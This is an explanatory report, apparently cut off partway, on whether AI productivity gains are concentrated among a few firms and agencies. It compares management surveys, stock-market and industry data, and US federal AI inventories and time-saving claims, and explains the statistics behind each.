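# Why AI productivity gains appear concentrated in a few adopters, and what that means for forecasts

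## What does it mean to say that AI's productivity gains are concentrated?

Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, companies and public bodies have adopted generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request. Many now also use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Economists want to know whether organisations produce more as a result. So far, many organisations use AI, but only a small minority credit it with a large effect on their results, and many see no effect at all. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the latest annual survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) write that AI's impact "remains concentrated".

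The claim that AI's productivity gains are concentrated can mean several things, depending on what writers count as a gain, which organisations they include, and which statistic they report. One person could correctly report that AI raised productivity by nearly 1% across 100 companies, while another correctly reports that it did nothing for the typical firm among them.

### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

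Productivity is output divided by the inputs used to produce it. The simplest measure is labour productivity, which is output per worker or per hour worked. If an insurance office settles 1,000 claims in 500 hours one month and 1,100 claims in the same hours the next, its labour productivity has risen 10%. The official US figures, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in the *Office of Productivity and Technology* section of its methods handbook, use output per hour and adjust output for price changes, so that higher prices alone do not count as higher productivity.

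The insurance office may have got its extra 10% by buying faster computers, and labour productivity alone cannot separate better ways of working from more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to do so. Economists write output as

Q = A × F(K, L)

where K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour, and A is whatever makes the same capital and labour yield more or less. TFP is A. Nobody observes A directly, so statisticians work out its growth by subtraction:

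growth of A ≈ growth of Q − (w_K × growth of K) − (w_L × growth of L)

The weights w_K and w_L are the shares of the value of output that go to capital and labour, and they add up to one. Suppose output grows 5%, hours stay the same, capital grows 10% and capital's share is 0.3. Labour productivity then grows 5%, of which three percentage points come from the extra capital and two from TFP growth.

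TFP is whatever growth in output measured inputs don't explain, so Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, a review of research on why businesses differ, calls it in some ways "a measure of our ignorance". It includes better management and any input that statisticians fail to count, such as a company's accumulated know-how. This matters for AI because most firms rent it. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 US finance executives in late 2025 and found that subscriptions, services and similar running costs made up 65% of AI spending at small firms and 54% at firms with 500 or more employees. Accountants don't count a chatbot subscription as capital, so extra capital per worker explained only about 15% of the productivity growth implied by the executives' answers, and the rest was counted as TFP.

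Company surveys usually measure revenue rather than output as statisticians define it. Baslandze and colleagues take the revenue growth that an executive credits to AI and subtract the employment growth credited to AI, so a firm whose executive credits AI with 1% more revenue and 0.5% fewer staff has a gain of 1.5%. Such figures are AI-attributed gains, meaning they record what someone believes AI caused. Revenue is also an imperfect proxy for output. Syverson warns that a firm with few rivals can look efficient simply because it can charge more. Revenue per employee also rises when a company replaces its own staff with bought-in services, including AI, because the ratio leaves out what the company pays for them.

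### Having AI, using it often, saving time and earning more

Headlines about "AI gains" conflate four different facts about an organisation, and the last is true of considerably fewer organisations than the first.

An adopter is an organisation that uses AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT, however lightly. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares three estimates of adoption, which differ widely. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's 1,719 respondents, surveyed across 97 countries in May and June 2026, said their organisation regularly used AI in some function. Among US businesses that buy through the payments company Ramp, 55.9% paid for an AI product in September 2026. In a nationally representative Census Bureau survey for the period ending 3 May 2026, 19.8% of US businesses said they had used AI in a business function in the previous two weeks.

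Most of that spread comes from differences in which organisations are surveyed and what they are asked. Over a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, and large organisations use more AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts adoption between November 2025 and January 2026 at 18% of US firms, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and then widened the question to any business function, so part of any rise across that date comes from the new question.

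Fewer firms use AI often than use it at all. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), covers nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, who used AI themselves for an average of about an hour and a half a week. The median small firm in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026. A firm like that counts as an adopter, and so does a software company whose engineers hand most of their coding to agents. Economists use the word "diffusion" for both a technology's spread to new firms and its heavier use inside firms that already have it.

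The evidence is strongest for time savings, because researchers can give AI to some workers and withhold it from others. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews such studies and puts the gains at roughly 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments, mostly on simple, well-defined tasks. Faster tasks don't necessarily make a firm more productive. If an analyst spends ten hours of a forty-hour week drafting and AI cuts that time by 40%, she saves four hours, a tenth of her week. Labour productivity rises only if she uses those hours to produce more or her employer pays her for fewer hours.

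In Denmark, the time workers reported saving with AI chatbots had little effect on their pay. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas's running review of the evidence, describes a study in which Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records. Where employers supplied chatbots and training, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Yet two years after ChatGPT's launch, the researchers could rule out effects larger than 2% on earnings or recorded hours. Their data do not measure what the workplaces produced, so the researchers cannot rule out that workers produced more without being paid for it.

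The last and rarest condition is earning more. McKinsey measures this by operating profit, or earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT). In its 2026 survey, 80% of respondents who use AI said it had made them personally more productive, while 37% of all respondents attributed any EBIT to it. A more productive firm's profit may not rise, because competition may force it to pass its savings on to customers. A firm may also raise its profit by cutting pay or raising prices, without becoming more productive.

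### Four ways to state concentration

Suppose 100 firms of equal size all use AI. Over a year it raises labour productivity by 10% in six of them, by 1% in 31, and not at all in the remaining 63. (The counts of six leading firms and 37 firms with any gain match shares in McKinsey's survey, but the sizes of the gains are invented.) The gains add up to 6 × 10 + 31 × 1 = 91 percentage points, so the mean gain is 0.91%. The median gain is zero because more than half the firms gained nothing. The six leading firms account for 60 of the 91 points, or about 66%.

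Here are four true statements about those firms:

- 63% of them gained nothing.
- 6% gained at least 5%.
- The top fifth, which is the six leaders plus fourteen of the firms that gained 1%, hold 74 of the 91 points, or 81% of all the gains.
- The mean gain is 0.91% and the median gain is zero.

None of the four is enough alone. The table changes the example in three ways to show where each statistic goes blind.

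| Case | No gain | Gain of 5% or more | Top fifth's share of gains | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 63% | 6% | 81% | 0.91% | 0 |
| Every gain a tenth as large | 63% | 0% | 81% | 0.09% | 0 |
| The 63 firms gain 1% instead of nothing | 0% | 6% | 48% | 1.54% | 1% |
| Ten of the 63 firms lose 2% | 63% | 6% | 104% | 0.71% | 0 |

The top fifth's share of the gains does not depend on how large the gains are. PwC (2026), the accounting and consulting firm, reports from interviews with 1,217 senior executives, mainly at large listed companies, that 20% of organisations capture 74% of AI's economic value. That may well be right, but it doesn't show whether the value is large enough to matter. The share also becomes misleading when some firms lose from AI, as firms in the middle of a costly reorganisation might. In the last row, the top fifth hold more than 100% of the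 net gain, which is arithmetically correct but doesn't usefully describe how the gains are distributed.

A measure based on a threshold, by contrast, depends on where the threshold is set. McKinsey's "high performers" are respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of EBIT and also call its value "significant", which is a subjective judgment. The 5% threshold is lower than it looks, because in a company that keeps 10% of its revenue as operating profit, 5% of EBIT is only 0.5% of revenue. That is far below the 10% productivity gain of the six firms in the example.

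A mean well above the median indicates a lopsided distribution. In the four-country survey, 89% of executives reported no effect on labour productivity, so the median was zero, while the estimated average boost was 0.29%. The mean, weighted by firm size, is the figure to use for national output, while the median describes what a randomly chosen manager is likely to have seen.

### How unequal firms were before AI

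Productivity varied widely among firms in the same industry long before any of them used AI chatbots. Syverson found that in narrowly defined US manufacturing industries, the plant at the 90th percentile of total factor productivity made, on average, 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as the plant at the 10th percentile. In India the ratio is above five to one.

Official data show the same pattern. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* presents statistics, compiled with the Census Bureau, on 86 manufacturing industries from 1987 to 2021. In the average industry in 2021, a plant at the 75th percentile produced about 2.6 times as much per hour as a plant at the 25th. The ratio for total factor productivity (TFP) was only about 1.7, because part of the gap in output per hour comes from differences in equipment. The output-per-hour ratio was about 4.1 in the tenth most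 unequal industry and 1.8 in the tenth least unequal.

These gaps persist, though firms' relative productivity changes from year to year. Syverson reports that a producer's TFP in one year predicts its TFP in the next with a coefficient of 0.6 to 0.8. A plant that is 30% above its industry's average this year would therefore be expected to be roughly 18–24% above it next year. That change of 6 to 12 points is about as large as the whole gain of the six leaders in the example, and it happens without AI. A 10% jump in one company's productivity in the year it installed AI is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of AI's effect.

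This baseline is limited because it measures how productive firms are, whereas the claim about AI is about changes in their productivity. If AI raised every firm's productivity by 1%, a two-to-one gap would remain two-to-one even though the gains were perfectly even. The long-standing gaps between firms therefore make uneven results unsurprising, but they do not show that AI's particular unevenness is normal. To show that, one would need to know how unevenly firms gained from earlier technologies, or whether gaps within industries have widened faster since firms took up AI. Any such test has to account for the existing trend, since the ratio rose from about 2.3 in 1987 to 2.6 in 2021.

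### Five explanations and what hangs on them

Five explanations compete to account for the distance between the leading adopters, the minority reporting the largest gains, and everybody else.

- **Complementary investment:** AI pays only after a firm has spent on training, data, software and redesigned work, and most firms have not finished spending.
- **Bottlenecks:** AI speeds up some steps of a job while a step it does not touch, such as a legal review, still sets the pace of the whole.
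- **Selection:** the leading adopters had better managers or faster growth before they used any AI.
- **Measurement error:** respondents misjudge what AI did, or revenue and profit register it late or badly.
- **Selective reporting:** firms publicise their successes and keep quiet about the rest.

A forecaster needs to know which of these explanations matters most because they imply different futures for the other firms. If complementary investment is the main explanation, the others are late and will mostly catch up. Laggards do sometimes close old productivity gaps. In a 2017 lecture summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, Syverson described an experiment in which Mumbai cotton mills raised their productivity by 17% after five months of management consulting. He also described the US iron ore industry, where output per worker was flat for nearly 30 years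 and then almost doubled after Brazilian producers entered the market. If bottlenecks are the main explanation, a firm can catch up only once it, or a better AI system, clears the slow step.

Selection is harder to interpret because it could work in two ways. Well-run firms may really get more out of AI, in which case the gains are real and will spread only as fast as good management does, which has historically been slow. Or well-run firms may have been about to grow anyway and are attributing that growth to AI, in which case part of the reported AI gain isn't real. Measurement error and selective reporting also make the gap partly an illusion, though measurement error can hide real gains at the 63 firms as easily as it can inflate those at the six. Syverson's lecture gives some reason to distrust self-assessment in general, because the scores companies give their own management have essentially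 no relation to their productivity.

Among the 100 firms, the mean gain rises from 0.91% to 10% if the other 94 eventually match the six leaders, and stays at 0.91% if the gap is permanent. If the six really gained 3% and the 31 gained nothing, the mean gain was 0.18% to begin with.

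## How unevenly are the reported gains spread across companies?

Most of the evidence comes from four surveys of managers: McKinsey's, by Tinkoff and colleagues; the one behind PwC's *Want ROI from AI?* (2026); the four-country survey that Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) report in full in *Firm Data on AI*; and the survey of US finance executives by Baslandze and colleagues. The teams asked different people about different outcomes, so their headline numbers aren't directly comparable.

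| Survey | Who answered | When | What they credited to AI | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey (Tinkoff and colleagues) | 1,719 people at all levels | 4 May–8 June 2026 | Part of operating profit (EBIT) | 37% credit AI with some EBIT; about 6% are high performers |
| PwC | 1,217 senior executives, 91% of them at listed companies and 76% at companies with $1 billion or more in revenue | October–November 2025 | Revenue and efficiency gains, compared with the sector's median | 20% of companies hold 74% of the gains |
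| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries | November 2025–January 2026 | Change in sales per employee over three years | 89% see no effect; the mean gain is 0.29% |
| Baslandze and colleagues | 734 US finance executives | Late 2025 | Change in revenue minus change in employment during 2025 | The mean gain is 0.6% |

### How many companies see AI in their profits

Both of McKinsey's shares are the same as in 2025, although organisations used AI more heavily over that year. Among organisations that use AI, the proportion scaling it across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44%. The proportion of respondents whose organisations use it in three or more functions rose from 51% to 56%. Wider use did not, at least within a year, lead more companies to credit AI with profit.

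The share of high performers may not really be flat, though. The high performers are only 92 of the 1,521 people who answered for organisations that use AI. Even if those 1,521 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 7%, and samples this small could easily miss a rise of 1.5 percentage points between the two surveys. On a base of 6%, that would be a quarter more high performers, which would matter a great deal to anyone forecasting how fast the gains will spread.

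The contrast with personal experience is better supported. About 1,200 respondents (80%) said AI had made them personally more productive, and the share hardly varied between chief executives and junior staff. About 640 credited AI with any profit at their organisation. Even if all 640 were among the 1,200, some 550 people, nearly half of those reporting personal gains, credited AI with no profit.

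Many respondents do report savings within individual business functions. Where organisations use AI in supply chain management, about 41% of respondents said it had cut that function's costs over the past year, and 38% of those using it in service operations said the same. In marketing and sales, 37% reported extra revenue. Most of the cost cuts were 10% or less, but savings like these ought to show up in profit more often than they do. Suppose a company has $100 million in revenue and $90 million in costs, leaving $10 million in operating profit. If its supply chain accounts for a tenth of those costs and AI makes it 6% cheaper, the company saves $540,000. That is just over 5% of its new profit, which would be enough to meet the high performers' profit threshold.

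The typical saving may be much smaller than 6%, or the cost of AI may offset part of it, since one in five respondents said running costs were limiting how much AI their organisation used. A department may also record a saving, such as fewer staff hours, that the company never turns into lower spending. McKinsey's survey answers cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but they show that gains within a function are much more common than large gains across the company.

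### What PwC counts as AI's value

PwC reports that 20% of companies capture 74% of the value from AI. If that figure measured dollars, a few very large companies could produce it by size alone. A company with $100 billion in revenue and a 1% gain makes an extra $1 billion, as much as fifty companies with $1 billion in revenue and a 2% gain each make in total.

According to the method note, however, PwC scored each company on the "sector-adjusted proportion of revenue and efficiency/cost gains attributable to AI". An executive at each company estimated how much AI had added to revenue and how much it had improved efficiency and cut costs. PwC averaged the efficiency and cost answers, combined the result with the revenue answer, and compared the total with the median for the company's sector. A score of zero therefore means that a company's gain matched its sector's median. Because the score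 is a proportion, a bank with $200 billion in revenue counts no more than a retailer with $1 billion.

PwC does not explain how it added up the scores to reach 74%. Its press release, *Three-quarters of AI’s economic gains being captured by just 20% of companies* (2026), refers to "AI's economic value", which suggests dollars. But a chart in PwC's *Want ROI from AI?* ranks companies by "AI fitness", an index of how well they manage and use AI, and gives the average gain score of each fifth: −2.6, 0.3, 4.6, 6.4 and 15.7 percentage points from the median. The top fifth accounts for 15.7 of the total 24.4 points, or 64%. Ranking the companies by gains instead would put the biggest gainers in the top fifth and raise its share, which could reach 74% without weighting companies by size. PwC therefore probably counted every company equally, in which case size does not explain the result.

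The sector adjustment is a bigger problem because it makes each score a distance from the median. PwC reports that the fittest fifth of companies perform 7.2 times as well as the rest, which it gets by dividing their score of 15.7 by the other companies' average of 2.2. But a ratio of distances from the median is not a ratio of gains. Calculating the gains requires adding the median back, and PwC doesn't give the median beside the chart or in its method note.

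In the chart, the bottom fifth averages 2.6 points below the median, so the median gain must have been at least 2.6 points unless some companies lost from AI. The table adds different possible medians back to PwC's five scores, treating all sectors alike for simplicity.

| Gain of the median company | Share of all gains held by the fittest fifth | Fittest fifth's gain as a multiple of the rest |
|---|---|---|
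| 0 points (PwC's scores as published) | 64% | 7.2 |
| 2.6 points | 49% | 3.8 |
| 5 points | 42% | 2.9 |

The gains are still uneven in every row, since an even split would give each fifth 20%. But 7.2 is probably too high by a factor of two or more, and the 74% would shrink in the same way if PwC calculated it from the adjusted scores.

### Why one average is 0.29% and another 0.6%

The gap between these averages is wider than it looks because they cover different periods. Yotzov and colleagues asked about three years, so their 0.29% is about 0.1% a year, while Baslandze and colleagues found 0.6% for 2025 alone. Both teams include economists from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, and both collected answers around the end of 2025.

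Neither geography nor the mix of firm sizes and sectors in the US sample accounts for the difference. Yotzov and colleagues report averages between 0.24% and 0.29% for the US, the UK and Germany, and only Australia's is higher, at 0.49%. Baslandze and colleagues get 0.6% for the US whether or not they weight their answers to match the economy.

The surveys' answer scales explain a little of the doubling. Yotzov and colleagues offered five options, scoring no impact as zero, a gain below 5% as 2.5% and a larger gain as 7.5%, with losses scored the same way but negative. Baslandze and colleagues offered seven, scoring "1 to 5%" as 3%, "5.1 to 10%" as 7.5% and anything above 10% as 15%. Suppose that out of 100 firms, 89 gained nothing, nine gained 3%, one gained 8% and one gained 15%. The true mean is 0.50%. The first method gives 0.38% and the second gives 0.50%. The first is lower mainly because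 a scale that stops at "more than 5%" understates the largest gains. The second result is about a third higher than the first, which is far short of a doubling.

How executives understood the questions probably matters more. Yotzov and colleagues asked for one figure, the effect on sales per employee. Baslandze and colleagues asked separately about revenue and employment, then subtracted the employment effect from the revenue effect to get an implied productivity gain. When they also asked directly about output per worker, executives credited AI with a gain of close to 2% for 2025, about three times the implied 0.6%. A finance chief can believe that staff get more done and also see that sales have barely moved. The implied gain for 2025 was about 0.8 percentage points larger at firms that put a high priority on using AI to develop products, and larger by the same amount at firms that stressed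 reaching customers. Firms that adopted AI to cut labour costs had no clear advantage. An executive who thinks of productivity as doing the same work in less time might therefore answer "no impact" to a single question about productivity but still report a rise in revenue.

The samples differ too. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed standing panels of business executives, and in the US and UK the panels' reports of sales and hiring have closely followed national output and employment for about ten years. Baslandze and colleagues combined a similar panel with finance executives reached through a professional association, the Nasdaq stock exchange and Duke University's alumni network. These finance executives may work at firms that use AI more. The larger survey deserves more weight for the typical firm. Both averages are well under 1%, and the published results don't show exactly how much of the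 gap each cause explains.

The four-country survey's most quoted figure, the 89% of firms that saw no effect from AI, includes firms that do not use it. These non-users make up 31% of the firms surveyed. If they all answered "no impact", about 16% of adopters saw some effect, compared with 11% of all firms, and the average gain per adopter is about 0.42%. Both figures are still low.

It is also well below the 37% of McKinsey's respondents who credit AI with some profit. Both figures can be right, because McKinsey's respondents more often work at very large organisations, and an executive might reasonably say that a saving worth 0.2% of revenue affected profit but not productivity.

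The choice of respondents can greatly change the reported gain. In February 2026, Morgan Stanley's *AI's Impact Accelerates* (2026) gave an average productivity gain of 11.5%, about forty times the four-country figure. The bank surveyed companies that had used AI for at least a year, in five sectors its analysts considered most likely to feel significant effects soon. The gap would remain even if the four-country figure left out firms that gained nothing, since the 11% of firms that reported any effect to Yotzov and colleagues averaged only about 2.6%. The 11.5% is best read as a figure for promising sectors, not for a whole economy.

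The two academic surveys agree on where the gains are largest. In the UK survey, firms in information and communications credited AI with an average gain of 0.8% over three years, and those in professional and scientific services with 0.5%. Every industry had a positive average. In the US survey, high-skill services and finance had the largest gains, with finance at about 0.8% for 2025. (The gains above 2% that Baslandze and colleagues mention for these sectors are expectations for 2026.) The best industries therefore gained perhaps three times the overall average, but still averaged less than 1% on these sales-based measures. Firms differ more within industries, where a large majority gained nothing and a few gained several per cent. A firm's industry is therefore a weak guide to whether it has gained.

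### Firms that sell AI and firms that use it

In stock-market and industry data, by contrast, a handful of industries and companies appear to be pulling far ahead of the rest. Much of the difference comes from mixing companies that sell AI with companies that buy it in the hope of producing more. The sellers make chips, run data centres, train models or build software on top of them. The four surveys mainly cover the buyers. Baslandze and colleagues write that they set out to measure the typical company, not the small set of firms that develop AI or build its infrastructure.

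When a company pays an AI seller $1 million a year, the seller's revenue rises by $1 million, perhaps without any new employees, and the customer's costs rise by the same amount. Until the customer uses the service to increase sales or cut other costs, revenue per employee rises at the seller but not at the customer, whose profit margin falls. Comparing the two companies during that time would suggest that AI helped only the seller, even if it later proves useful to the customer.

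*Apollo analysis shows no one besides the biggest tech giants is seeing* (Wheatley, 2026) describes an analysis by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. In October 2026, Slok compared Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Average revenue per worker at the seven rose from $550,000 in 2022 to almost $800,000 in 2026, an increase of up to 45%. At the other 493, it has hovered around $550,000 since 2019. Profit margins rose sharply at the seven from the third quarter of 2023 and stayed more or less flat at the rest. Slok concludes that AI has not yet paid off outside the technology sector.

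Slok is right that nothing dramatic has happened at the 493, but comparing them with the seven is a poor test of gains from using AI, because the two groups don't cleanly separate AI sellers from AI users. Among the seven, Nvidia sells chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet rent out computing power, but Tesla mostly sells cars and Apple mostly sells devices. Meta earns its money from advertising, where it uses AI heavily. The 493 include companies such as Oracle and Broadcom that do a large business in AI infrastructure.

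An average across 493 companies would also hide the concentration that the surveys describe. Suppose AI had raised revenue per worker by 10% at 6% of them, about 30 companies, and the others had gained nothing. The average would rise by 0.6%, or about $3,300 on a base of $550,000, too little to see on a chart. We would expect a flat line whether McKinsey's high performers are real and everyone else is waiting, or AI has done nothing. The flat line does rule out a large gain at the typical big company.

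Profit margins are also a weak measure of AI gains because many other things affect them. *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (Slok, 2026) gives sector figures for August in which health-care margins have halved since 2015, a decline that began long before companies could buy a chatbot. Margins have stayed near 6% in consumer staples and near 8% in consumer discretionary goods. If AI had added half a point to health-care margins, the decline would have hidden it.

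Slok also writes that mainstream companies are pulling back and treating AI as a "cost center that weighs on margins". McKinsey's survey responses support only part of this. One in five respondents said that running costs had limited their use of AI, but 60% expected their organisation to spend more on it over the next year. That spending can keep AI sellers' revenue rising for some time, though their market value depends on more than revenue. Slok argued in *AI* (2026) that investors who pay today's prices for AI companies are assuming that margins at the other 493 companies will eventually rise. Most users have yet to report such gains.

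Industry statistics raise the same difficulty. In early November 2026, Morgan Stanley calculated that about 83% of recent US productivity growth came from 12 industries with high "AI exposure", according to the Chinese financial site 中金在线 (*美国约83%的生产率增长来自12个高AI暴露行业 其余52个行业增长乏力甚至萎缩*, 2026). Productivity grew weakly or shrank in the other 52 industries. AI exposure is a rating of how much of an industry's work AI could in principle affect. The bank measured productivity as output per employee, according to another Chinese report, 智通财经's *AI是引擎还是杀手？* (2026).

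Twelve industries out of 64 is 19%, so the result resembles PwC's. But industries differ enormously in size, and an industry's contribution to national productivity growth depends on size as well as on speed. Leaving aside workers who move between industries, it is roughly

contribution ≈ industry's share of total output × growth in its output per employee

Suppose national productivity grows by 2.4%, as it did over the four quarters of 2025. The 12 industries then contribute 2.0 percentage points of that growth. If they produce 20% of the country's output, their productivity must have grown by 10%, compared with 0.5% in the other industries. If they produce 40%, it grew by 5%, compared with 0.7% in the others. Without the output shares, we can't tell from the 83% figure or the count of 12 out of 64 how far ahead the leading industries are.

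An earlier version of the analysis, reported by Fortune (2026), can be used to check roughly how much AI use could have contributed. The quarter of industries with the highest exposure supplied 1.7 of the 2.4 points of growth in 2025, compared with 0.7 points a year before. If those industries produce, say, a third of all output, their output per employee grew by about 5% in 2025, up from about 2% the year before. This three-point acceleration is several times the gain in sales or revenue per employee that executives credited to AI in the two academic surveys, which was below 1% even at information and finance firms. When Baslandze and colleagues asked about output per worker, executives in finance and high-skill services credited AI with about 2% or more for 2025, but their answers on revenue suggest that most of this had not yet reached sales. Industry output is measured largely from sales,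 so the smaller figures are the better comparison. Unless executives are badly underestimating AI's effect on their sales, something other than AI use explains most of the acceleration.

Capital investment is the most likely explanation. 中金在线 reports that the growth comes more from capital spending than from productivity gains from AI itself. An industry can raise its output per employee by buying expensive servers, without any growth in total factor productivity. Baslandze and colleagues found the reverse at the typical user, where extra capital explained little of the gain. They attribute the contrast to a small set of large technology firms that build the data centres and cloud services that other companies rent. If so, the industry figures combine a boom in producing AI with any gains from using it, and only the gains from use belong in an account of how unevenly adopters benefit.

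Shrinking payrolls could also be part of the explanation. 智通财经 reports that employment in the highly exposed industries has begun to fall, and output per employee rises when a company produces the same amount with fewer people. That would be a real productivity gain if AI does the missing workers' jobs, but not if companies had over-hired a few years earlier or had begun to buy from contractors what they used to make themselves.

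### What the sources agree on

Estimates of the average gain range from 0.29% to 11.5%, mostly because the research teams asked different people to estimate different things. The sources agree that far more companies use AI than credit it with a measurable effect on output or profit, and that a small group of users reports gains several times larger than the rest. That group is 6% in McKinsey's research, a fifth in PwC's, and roughly one in six adopters in the work of Yotzov and colleagues, where it includes everyone who reported any effect. In studies that sampled firms broadly, the average gain in sales or revenue per employee is below 1%.

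The agreement among the four surveys is weaker evidence than it might seem, because all four rely on managers' own judgments of what AI caused. Company accounts offer some independent support that the typical large firm has not gained much, since a big gain there would have raised revenue per worker across Apollo's 493 companies. But the accounts can't confirm the leaders' gains, because there are too few leaders to move an average. The evidence that a minority of users is far ahead therefore comes only from that minority's own reports.

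## Do government agencies show the same pattern?

AI use is lopsided across the US government, much as it is across companies. It is harder to say whether the gains are lopsided too, because few agencies have measured any. A company that gains from AI should eventually see the effect in its sales or costs. Most public services have no price, so if an agency gets better at paying pensions or inspecting food, the improvement doesn't appear in any sales figures.

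National statistics are little help in measuring productivity gains in government agencies, because US statisticians value most government services at what they cost to provide. If an office handles the same number of claims with a tenth fewer staff, its recorded output falls with its wage bill, so its labour productivity appears unchanged.

Analysts count hours saved, cases closed or money recovered, but any of these can improve without a rise in productivity. As in companies, saved hours may not lead to extra output. An agency may clear cases faster by paying for overtime or by deciding them carelessly, and a fraud unit may recover more money because there is more fraud.

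### What the federal inventories count

Each year US civilian agencies list their uses of AI, such as call-centre voice bots and tools that summarise clinical notes, for the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. In *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023.

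Some of that growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425, and a spokeswoman cited in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* said the agency had started listing research projects it used to leave out. Without NASA, the government-wide rise is about 50%. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105% from a 2024 total of 1,757, whereas Wirtschafter's percentage implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. Agencies also disagree about what belongs on the list. Some entered statistical programming languages such as R as uses of AI, occasionally more than once.

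Five agencies account for 52% of the 3,611 entries: Health and Human Services (447), NASA (425), Veterans Affairs (367), Energy (340) and Justice (314). Wirtschafter's breakdown by size is just as uneven.

| Agency size | Agencies reporting | Average uses per agency | Share of all uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (more than 15,000 employees) | 13 | 211 | 76% |
| Midsize (1,000 to 14,999) | 17 | 48 | about 22% |
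| Small (under 1,000) | 11 | 5 | 2% |

Most of this reflects the size of the agencies. The 11 small agencies together listed 60 uses, more than five per 1,000 employees. Veterans Affairs (VA) has at least 95,000 employees, the number signed up for its chatbot, so its 367 uses come to fewer than four per 1,000. An entry can also be a tool that ten people have tried or one that the whole department uses every day, so the counts are a poor measure of how intensively an agency uses AI.

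Nearly 60% of the AI uses with a known stage were pilots or still in preparation, and agencies had retired roughly 9%. About three in ten, or some 1,100, were in regular operation.

The inventories don't show how many of those uses have produced a measured result. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists every field on the form. There is a field for the "expected benefits and positive outcomes" of each use, but none for what happened afterwards, what it cost, or why an agency retired it. Agencies can also drop a retired use from the inventory after a year. Adding a field for results might not help much by itself, because more than 85% of the deployed uses that OMB classes as high-impact are missing some of the required risk information.

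The guidance also lets agencies report the most common uses collectively, including drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code. An agency can enter all the drafting its employees do with AI as one line. Companies most often report time savings from these same uses, which are also widespread in government. Eric Ueland of OMB said that in 2025 more than three-quarters of the agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act, which covers the largest ones, gave a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

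### Hours that staff say they save

VA GPT, the staff chatbot at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), is among the most quoted federal AI successes. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reports that VA has signed up over 95,000 users, who say in surveys that they save an average of two to three hours a week.

If every user saved as much time as survey respondents reported, VA would gain 190,000 to 285,000 hours a week, equivalent to roughly 4,750 to 7,100 full-time staff. That is an upper limit at best, because some people who sign up for a chatbot rarely open it, and those who answer a survey about it are probably more enthusiastic than the rest. A survey of users also has no comparison group of similar staff without the tool, and people are poor judges of how much time software saves them. VA has not shown that its staff saw more patients or settled more claims in the hours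 they reported saving.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, aims to save one million staff hours. According to Nextgov's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026), a senior official said the share of staff who regularly use AI had risen from about 15% to 70%, and that this "equates to" about 400,000 hours. The wording suggests that GSA estimated the hours from the number of users instead of timing any work. The official credited another 500,000 hours to employees who pointed out tasks the agency could drop or simplify. Those savings may be real, but they make up more than half of the combined 900,000 hours, and an agency can stop doing a pointless task without AI.

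The British government has evaluated a similar tool more extensively. In the last three months of 2024, the UK's Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. Its 2025 report on the trial gives an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or two hours and ten minutes over a five-day week, which is well within VA's range. The agreement is weak evidence, though, because both figures are self-reported.

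The UK Department for Business and Trade ran a closer evaluation over the same autumn. It gave out 1,000 Copilot licences, and its evaluators watched some staff do set tasks with and without the tool. Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better, though they saved very little time on emails. They made slides faster but worse, and they analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive.

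The evaluators could have missed a modest productivity gain, because productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation and they collected little data on it. But the observed tasks suggest why saving 26 minutes might not produce 26 minutes' worth of output. If someone uses Copilot to make slides faster but worse, and a colleague has to fix them, a survey of Copilot users will capture the time saved but not the colleague's extra work.

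### Disability claims, from 141 days to 81

VA's other well-known result, a drop in the average time to process a disability claim, doesn't depend on anyone's estimate. In April 2026 Margarita Devlin, a senior official in VA's benefits arm, told a House committee that the average had fallen from 141 days in January 2025 to 81. Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026) covers the hearing and Automated Decision Support, the AI tool that drew most attention there. The tool retrieves records and checks them against the rules. If a sailor's claim depends on having served within 12 nautical miles of certain coasts, for example, the tool looks up where and when the sailor served, checks whether the records meet the condition, and shows the result to a claims processor, who decides the claim.

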